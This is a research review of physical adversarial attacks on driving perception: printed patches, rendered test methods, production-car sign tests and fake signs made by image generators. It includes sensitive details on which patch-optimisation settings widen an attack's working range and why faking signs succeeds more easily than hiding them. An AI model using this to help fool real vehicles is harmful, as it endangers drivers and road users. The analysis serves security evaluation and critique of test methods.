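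Pixel size can cause errors even in a purely digital test, because software resizes the patch when inserting it and often resizes the whole image again for the model. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) addresses this problem and displays its patches on screens in the physical test, which makes their size and position easy to control. However, a screen emits its own light, so the test leaves out ink and most effects of lighting. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) shows that attacks can exploit small differences in camera processing to target one type of camera, so photographs from a phone are imperfect evidence about a car's camera.

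These errors can also change which attack appears strongest. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patterned strips laid around a car with a patch on its roof. The strips worked better digitally, but the roof patch worked better once printed.

### APRICOT

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) produced *APRICOT*, the first public collection of photographs of printed patches in everyday surroundings. They designed 60 patches to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple or a person. They made one round and one square patch for each combination of ten objects and three detectors. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches with their phones, indoors and outdoors.

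For comparison, the researchers pasted each patch into 15 unrelated images. The table gives the share of images in which the detector the patch was designed for reported the intended object. "Small" patches cover less than 10% of the image.

| Detector | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, small | Photographed, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
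| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Braunegg and colleagues conclude that patches become less effective in the real world, but much of the drop in their overall figures comes from patch size. The digitally pasted patches covered 5–25% of the image, while the printed patches in the photographs typically covered about 2%. Among small patches, the photographed ones were more effective against Faster R-CNN than the pasted ones. Separating the effect of printing from that of size would require a rendering of each photographed view.

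The photographed patches more often made the detectors report some other object, such as a kite or a doughnut. Counting the intended object as well, this happened in 20–43% of photographs. There was no control with an ordinary colourful card of the same shape, which the detectors might also have reported as a kite. Only 1.5% of the photographs were taken from more than 45° to the side.

### REAP

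Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, took the opposite approach and rendered patches onto 14,651 real traffic signs in street photographs. For each sign, their program finds four points on the outline and calculates the perspective from them. It then adjusts the patch to the light with

new brightness = α × patch brightness + β,

where β is the brightness of the sign's dark areas and α is the difference between its light and dark areas. If the dark areas have a brightness of 0.2 and the light ones 0.6, a patch pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.4.

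To check the rendering, the researchers photographed 11 signs in four settings, each with and without a printed patch. Rendering the patch with full perspective, rather than only moving and resizing it, reduced the error in its corner positions by about a third. The remaining colour error was about 11% of the brightness range. This comparison did not test whether a detector failed on both the photograph and the rendering.

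A patch of about 25 by 25 centimetres raised the share of signs that Faster R-CNN missed or misclassified from 4.3% to 15.4%, and two patches of 25 by 51 centimetres raised it to 50.0%. The two larger patches would cover over a third of a stop sign 91 centimetres wide. The paper's conclusion that patch attacks are less effective than previously believed therefore applies mainly to small patches.

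In a simpler version with 11 types of sign, Hingun and colleagues compared their method with the common practice of using one artificial picture of each sign. For the small patch, success rates on artificial signs were 57–89%, depending on the detector, but only 28–39% on real ones. The ranking of sign types by vulnerability also differed. Some of this gap comes from variation among real signs of the same type rather than from realistic rendering, since the researchers designed and tested each artificial-sign patch on the same picture.

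A better test of realism removed one correction at a time. Without the lighting correction, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points against the detector YOLOF and by 14 against Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective had much less effect. This fits Schack and colleagues' finding that lighting is harder to reproduce than geometry.

### How AdvScene fixes a patch to a surface

REAP has only one view of each sign, so it can't follow a patch as a car approaches. AdvScene, by Yuan and Zhang, reconstructs a real scene with Gaussian splatting, inserts a patch, and renders it from new viewpoints. An existing attack designs the patch for a single image (the anchor view), and the pattern then stays fixed.

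Inserting the patch is difficult because many arrangements of blobs look correct from the anchor view. In some of them, blobs float in front of the sign, like the misplaced lane marking in the earlier example. The blobs already on the sign are in the right position but are too coarse to reproduce a detailed pattern. AdvScene therefore keeps them in place, changes only their colour and opacity, and adds many small new blobs.

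To position the new blobs, the program takes the nearest points within the patch area, fits a flat plane through them, and puts the blobs on it. This prevents blobs from ending up on the background behind a thin sign. The program then minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

- the difference from the attacked image inside the patch area, in the anchor view;
- the difference from the clean scene outside that area, in the anchor view;
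- colour changes outside the patch in other views;
- opacity outside the patch in other views, which indicates floating blobs;
- the distance of the new blobs from the surface.

For a blob that has moved a distance Δ off the surface, the last term is (min(|Δ|, τ)/τ)². If τ were 1 centimetre, the term would be 0.25 for a blob 5 millimetres off the surface and 1 for any blob more than 1 centimetre off. The program also sets a hard limit on how far each blob can move.

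Yuan and Zhang switched off one part of their method at a time and concluded that every part contributes. The new blobs clearly do, because without them the error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Fixing the blobs to the surface reduced the depth error in other views only from 0.135 to 0.124, and the two terms for other views hardly changed any of the reported errors.

### The matched test on seven scenes

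Yuan and Zhang tested AdvScene on three traffic signs (stop, slow and speed limit) and four everyday objects (a book, a binder, an envelope and a laptop), using an average of about 305 photographs per scene. They attached a printed patch to each object, recovered the camera positions and rendered the same views. For comparison, they overlaid an image of the patch on the same clean renderings, adjusting its shape to the viewpoint. The table gives the share of images in which a classifier reported the attacker's chosen label.

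| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
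| over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| all | all | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

In the close, steep views, the printed patch worked in about one photograph in 500, but the overlay predicted success in 60% of views. A tester relying on overlays would have reported a serious weakness that the printed patch did not cause.

Yuan and Zhang explain that the overlay keeps a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses at an angle. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 1–3 metres the printed patch worked best at steep angles, and the overlay underestimated how well it worked there. The photographs taken at that distance and those angles may show mainly one or two objects, but the paper doesn't break the results down by object. AdvScene's 0.00% is weaker evidence than its result at 1–3 metres, because a badly rendered patch would also fail. At 1–3 metres, the patch still worked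 in 61.63% of steep views.

### What the 99.30% agreement leaves out

The paper reports the test result as 99.30% consistency, which is 100% minus the difference between the two overall averages. By the same measure, the overlay scores 93.54% despite its 60-point error in close, steep views. Someone who ignored the images and predicted 50% success would score 95.26%.

AdvScene predicts too little success in some rows and too much in others, so the errors partly cancel. If every row counts equally, AdvScene's average error is 6.3 percentage points, compared with 19.0 for the overlay. It is therefore clearly better overall, but much less accurate than 99.30% suggests. The paper doesn't report how often a photograph and its rendering agreed. Two unrelated sets of results with these overall success rates would agree in about 50% of pairs.

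Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene was less accurate than the overlay. In nearly head-on views, it predicted a success rate of 42.17%, but the real rate was 24.70%, an error of 17 points compared with 11 for the overlay. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. AdvScene renders the patch's digital colours, so faded ink and camera blur may also contribute to the error.

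This weakness matters for driving, where a car has to recognise a sign from tens of metres away. Results sorted by size in pixels would carry over to driving more easily than results sorted by distance, because a book 25 centimetres wide at 6.7 metres looks as large as a 75-centimetre stop sign at 20 metres. The test also used only one model, a classifier that labels the whole image, so it doesn't show whether AdvScene predicts the failures of a detector that has to find the sign first.

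### The working range in 28 driving scenes

Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene without printed patches on 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving recordings. The patches were meant to hide the signs from the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. For each scene, the program varied nine settings, including distance, viewing angle and the sign's position in the image. It produced 2,457 views per scene, using 91 values per setting and three slightly different versions of each. The researchers call the set of views in which a patch works its operational envelope.

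The attack gain was highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away, more steeply than in a separate set of 59 scenes built around single objects, such as books and benches. The decline was also uneven. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way gives a more frontal view of the sign and moving it the other way gives a more oblique one. The two detectors were most affected by different changes, so a working range measured for one doesn't apply to the other.

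These results are plausible, but no photographs support them. Yuan and Zhang restrict their main conclusions to the near and medium distances where the matched test agreed well, and signs seen from a car are mostly further away. The program also appears to have changed one setting at a time, whereas distance, angle and image position all change together as a real car approaches a sign.

### Which design techniques widened the range

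In the scenes with single objects, Yuan and Zhang compared common techniques for making patches more robust. The most important was expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern over many sampled views. Without it, patches worked almost only near the anchor view. Sampling rotations of up to 5° and size changes of up to 5% helped only a little. Sampling rotations of up to 20° and sizes from 70% to 125% considerably widened the range of views in which patches worked. Extending this to 30° and sizes from 60% to 140% brought no consistent improvement.

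Nearly all of the benefit came from varying the geometry. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression, or only for lower camera resolution, worked almost nowhere, although combining these with geometric changes helped somewhat across distances. Larger patches were stronger but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. When a patch designed for one object was placed on another of the same kind, such as a different book, it was barely more effective than no patch.

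In AdvScene, the penalty for unprintable colours made almost no difference, and the penalty for roughness helped slightly in some views. But AdvScene's renderings reproduce any colour the optimiser chooses, so they can't show how much the colour penalty would help a printed patch. AdvScene also didn't vary the lighting. The relightable blobs that Lou and colleagues used for vehicle textures could allow this, but the tester would still need to photograph the printed patch in different light to check the result.

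## Testing on real vehicles

Testers in the photograph tests chose the detector and could inspect it. The software in a production car is secret, so a tester can only put a sign or marking in front of the car and observe what the dashboard displays or how the car moves.

In a widely reported 2019 test, stickers on the road led a Tesla in auto-steer mode into the oncoming lane at a junction (Tencent Keen Security Lab, *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). Tesla called the attack unrealistic, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*. The car ran software version 18.6.1, according to Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, so the result is weak evidence about cars sold today.

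### Four production cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production car models from 2023 and 2024. They used three attacks that hide signs, RP2, SIB and FTE, all of which had failed to make a simulated car run the stop line in the 2023 study. But in physical tests, these attacks had worked on networks they were not designed for, which made them the best candidates for a car with unknown software. The researchers optimised patterns on two openly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed them for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs.

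One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, giving five pairings of car and sign. Combining these pairings with three attacks and two detectors gave 30 combinations, each run three times. A person drove the car past the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h). The attack succeeded if the dashboard did not display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

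In 28 of the 30 combinations, the patterns had no effect in any run. In the other two, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car (C2 in the paper), they worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar networks in the original paper | Combinations that worked on production cars |
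|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack with the best published record never worked in Wang and colleagues' test, although its paper had reported a success on one unidentified production car. Wang and colleagues had to reproduce all three attacks because nobody had released the code, but poor copies are unlikely to explain the result. On the detectors the attacks were designed for, the copies succeeded about as often as the originals or more often. Part of the drop from 51.6% to 6.67% probably comes from a change of measure, since the older papers generally counted frames and the new test counted whole drives.

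Three runs per combination is also very few. The paper argues that it can't calculate the uncertainty for a single combination because all three runs agreed, but an exact binomial interval works in that case too. At 95% confidence, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%. The overall result is more convincing than any single combination, because none of the 84 runs across 28 combinations succeeded.

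The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because it counts all sales of five brands, but the researchers tested only four. They listed the other as a decoy to protect the companies' identities. Without the decoy, the share is between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand is the decoy, and even that range assumes that every model of a brand uses the same software.

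### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found that some cars kept a sign in memory after it was hidden, which likely explains many of the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars, C2, C3 and C4, still treated the sign as present in every run, even after a minute, but C1 never did. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, while C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign until they had passed its position.

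This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. To hide a sign, the pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign and store it. To fake one, a single false detection is enough. If the attack succeeds with probability fᵢ at moment i, and the m moments are independent, then

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ,

faking = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ).

If an attack has a 90% chance of working at each of ten moments in a drive, it hides a sign in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of drives and fakes one in 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or almost 100%. An attack with a 10% chance at each moment would still fake a sign in 65% of drives. To hide a sign in 90% of drives, an attacker needs a success rate of about 99% at each moment.

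Like neighbouring frames, the moments are probably not independent, because the print, the light, the camera and the network stay the same throughout the approach. If the attack always worked at every moment or at none, hiding and faking would both succeed in 90% of drives. The real figures probably lie between those for independence and those for complete dependence. The tests on the production cars also suggest strong dependence between drives, because each of the 30 combinations gave the same result all three times.

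The number of moments is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues calculate it as

m = d / (v·t),

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the shortest time in which it can store a sign. They know only that one second is enough. At 30 mph, with a detection distance of 30 metres, a t of one second gives 2.2 moments, and a t of 0.05 seconds gives 45. With a 90% chance at each moment, hiding would succeed in 79% of drives in one case and 0.9% in the other.

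The researchers averaged over this range of t and over three speeds to estimate how the attacks would perform against a car with sign memory. When they tested each attack on the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid the sign in 56.8% of frames but in only an estimated 6.6% of drives. For SIB, the figures were 87.1% and 45.1%, and for FTE 47.5% and 5.2%. On six detectors they were not designed for, the three attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames on average and in an estimated 12.6% of drives.

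Counting drives instead of frames can also reverse a ranking. SIB has one version for hiding signs and another for faking them. On the detector SIB was designed for, the hiding version looked about three times as effective as the faking version when the researchers counted frames. When they counted drives, they estimated that the faking version was 87.6% effective and the hiding version 45.1%.

Memory can't explain all the results on the production cars. All six stop-sign attacks on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and the only car the attacks fooled, C2, does have it. The two successful patterns must have kept the sign hidden throughout a slow approach, so C2's network was evidently very vulnerable to them. A stored map can't explain the failures either, because the signs were temporary and were not on any map.

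The low speed probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres at 5 mph, compared with 2.2 seconds at about 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding an object in each second, its chance of hiding the object for the whole distance is 24% at the lower speed and 79% at the higher one. The 6.67% result may therefore understate the risk at normal speeds, and nobody has repeated the test at a higher speed.

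### A fake sign from an image generator

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested their attack on production cars. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions. DiffSign searches for a picture that looks like graffiti or a logo but that a detector classifies as a traffic sign. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took DiffSign's pictures for real signs.

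The researchers used two cars of different brands and tried to make them display a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" warning. The picture was either straight ahead or to the side. For each arrangement, a driver passed the picture ten times on a sunny afternoon while an observer in the back watched the displays. Between runs, the researchers drove the car away and made sure its sign memory was clear. The false sign appeared in 97% of all runs.

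The gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't show that DiffSign is a much stronger attack than the older ones, because Wang and colleagues tested only hiding on the production cars, while Ma and colleagues tested only faking, which should be far easier according to the memory formula. A digital comparison on eight open detectors is better evidence of DiffSign's strength. Its fake stop sign succeeded in 82.7% of images on average. SIB's succeeded in 98.6% on the detector it was designed for, but in only 17.0% on average over all eight.

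The production-car test also lacks a control with an ordinary picture of similar shape and colours. A symbol on the dashboard doesn't mean that a car would brake. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in the CARLA simulator, where the car stopped for DiffSign's fake stop sign in all ten runs and never for the older attacks. They attribute the difference to range, because a detector recognised DiffSign's picture from 30 metres away but SIB's only from about 15.

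An open detector reported the fake stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. The paper argues that sign memory would make the attack fully effective even at night. This is plausible because a car with sign memory may need to detect the sign only once, but the researchers didn't test the production cars after dark.

### Feeding faults into a full-size car

None of these sign tests let the car's software react by steering or braking, but in Lambertenghi and colleagues' tests on a Volkswagen Passat, the driving system controlled the car. They used 72 perturbations, such as blur, noise and simulated fog, with 41 for camera images and 31 for LiDAR data. Each perturbation follows a fixed formula and isn't optimised against the network. A failure therefore shows that the system is sensitive to that kind of disturbance, but a system that passes could still fail on a pattern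 chosen by a search.

The researchers first applied the perturbations to a 128-second recording, then replayed recorded data on the car's computers to measure processing times, and finally altered the live sensor data while the car drove. The replay ruled out some perturbations because the software has only 33 milliseconds for each camera image and 200 for each LiDAR scan. One existing snow simulation needed about 35 seconds per scan, but a simplified version needed 1.6 milliseconds, so it could run on the road.

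Results on recordings were an unreliable guide to driving performance for LiDAR as well as for cameras. The LiDAR system groups nearby points into objects and plans a path around them. Randomly removing points reduced detections on the recording to 74% of normal, yet the car completed the route at the highest strength. Impulse noise, which displaces scattered points, left 96% of detections intact, but the car failed at all three strengths. On the road, the researchers noticed that parked cars briefly disappeared from the detections. An average over the recording hides such gaps, but even a short one may cause a planner to react badly when passing a parked car.

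Over all usable perturbations, the rank correlation between error on recordings and failure on the road was 0.56 for the camera network. For LiDAR, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. The paper also reports that, for the camera network, none of the five settings with the largest error on recordings was among the five with the highest failure rate on the road. But most settings appear to have had only one run, so dozens of them tie at a failure rate of 100% and the choice of five among them is arbitrary. The correlations are better evidence, and they suggest that recordings are a useful but unreliable guide to which disturbances to test on the road.

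Even when a simulated fault is fed into a moving car, it can differ from a real one. The original steering network had completed its route with simulated raindrops at full strength, but with real raindrops it failed in all three runs, after 35–61% of the route. The route with real raindrops was longer, which may account for some of the difference, but the simulated drops were evidently a poor substitute for real ones.

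Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained the network further on a mix of ordinary and perturbed images. They compared the two versions on a wet road, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with raindrops, doing three runs in each condition. The original network completed 1 of the 12 runs and the retrained one completed all 12. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself rather than the perturbed images. The study did not include a third network trained further on ordinary images alone. That kind of control showed how much KING's dangerous scenarios added. All driving took place on the street where the researchers had collected the training data, and they did not test the retrained network against an adversarial pattern.

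### Small cars and what scale changes

A model car can crash without hurting anyone, so researchers can let an attack continue even if it causes a crash. In *Beyond Crash*, a small Donkey Car followed another vehicle that displayed patterns on a phone screen. The driving model, TCP, ran on a separate computer and sent steering commands over Wi-Fi. The car was instructed to drive straight ahead. Without a pattern, it steered by 1.4° on average in one indoor setting and 0.3° in the other.

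| Pattern on the phone | Average steering, setting 1 | Average steering, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 20.5° to the left | not tested |
| Right | 13.1° to the right | 10.0° to the right |

A pattern meant to keep the car straight brought the steering back close to zero in both settings. The paper presents this as evidence that the attack can redirect a physical car to a chosen destination, as it did on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The experiment shows only that the patterns changed the steering in the intended direction, because the car was not following a route or crossing a junction. There was also no control with a random pattern on the phone, and printed patterns were not tested.

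*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* used two other small vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, though its main measurements come from the X3 alone. Each attack had ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack. Most of the attacks altered data inside the vehicle's software, and the one exception used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the track.

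The false lines changed the robot's steering command by an average of 0.27, in the command's own units, compared with 0.42 for projected gradient descent applied to the camera images. This comparison is a poor guide to the relative strength of physical and digital attacks. According to the stated settings, the digital attack started from random noise of up to 1 unit per pixel value and then took ten steps of 0.01, so the search could move each value by at most 0.1 and most of the change was random noise. Unlike projecting lines, computing the digital attack also overloaded the robot's computer and cut the frame rate by 68.5%, so some of the steering error may come from late commands.

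The same paper reports that the attacks' effects were clearest at 1–2 m/s. Above 3 m/s, the vehicle was unsteady even without an attack, which made any effect harder to measure. The JetRacer was 18% more susceptible than the other vehicle to false steering commands inserted after the network, so a result from one small platform may not hold even for another small platform.

Testing on a small-scale car can also make a steering attack look more effective than it would be at full size, because the small car can make turns that a full-size car can't make at the equivalent speed. A one-tenth-scale car driving at 1.5 m/s passes its surroundings as quickly, relative to its size, as a full-size car at 15 m/s. If a pattern makes the small car turn with a radius of one metre, the equivalent radius for the full-size car is ten metres. The sideways acceleration, v²/r, is 2.25 m/s² for the small car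 and 22.5 m/s² for the full-size one. The small car can make the turn easily, but the full-size car would skid, or its steering limits would prevent the turn.

An indoor track for small cars also has no low sun and usually no wet asphalt, two of the conditions in which the Passat's original network failed. Small cars are useful for checking whether an adversarial pattern still works when seen through a real camera and whether the car recovers from the error, but they can't replace a full-size test of how far the car leaves its lane.

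### Sites, drivers and disclosure

Wang and colleagues ran their tests on the roof of a parking structure with no other people or vehicles present. They made sure the patterns were not visible from any public road and kept to the site's speed limit of 5 mph. Changing the signs and driving back to the start took over two hours per car, even with only three runs per sign. They considered 30 runs per sign but estimated these would take at least ten hours, during which the daylight would change too much for a fair comparison.

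In the sign tests, human drivers provided most of the protection because they controlled the car and the software under test only had to display a sign. This is safe, but it doesn't show how an automated system would respond. Lambertenghi and colleagues let the software drive at 20 km/h on a public street with parked cars. They count contact with a parked car as a collision but don't mention a safety driver. Anyone reporting such a test should say who could take over and whether a recorded collision was an actual impact or a moment when someone intervened. Otherwise, readers can't judge the risk or compare the collision rate with one from a simulator.

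Keen Security Lab presented its findings to Tesla, according to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*. Tesla fixed a separate flaw that had let the researchers take over the steering, but MIT Technology Review reports that the company dismissed the sticker attack. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers of all four cars they tested, including those whose cars had resisted every attack. Under an agreement with the companies, they named five possible models without revealing which four they had tested.

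Ma and colleagues hid details in their photographs that could identify the brands, but they plan to release their code and all the pictures they generated. This protects the manufacturers more than the drivers, because anyone could try the pictures on any car. Anonymity also makes the results harder to check, because other researchers can't retest C2 after a software update. Only its manufacturer can easily find out whether the two successful patterns still work.
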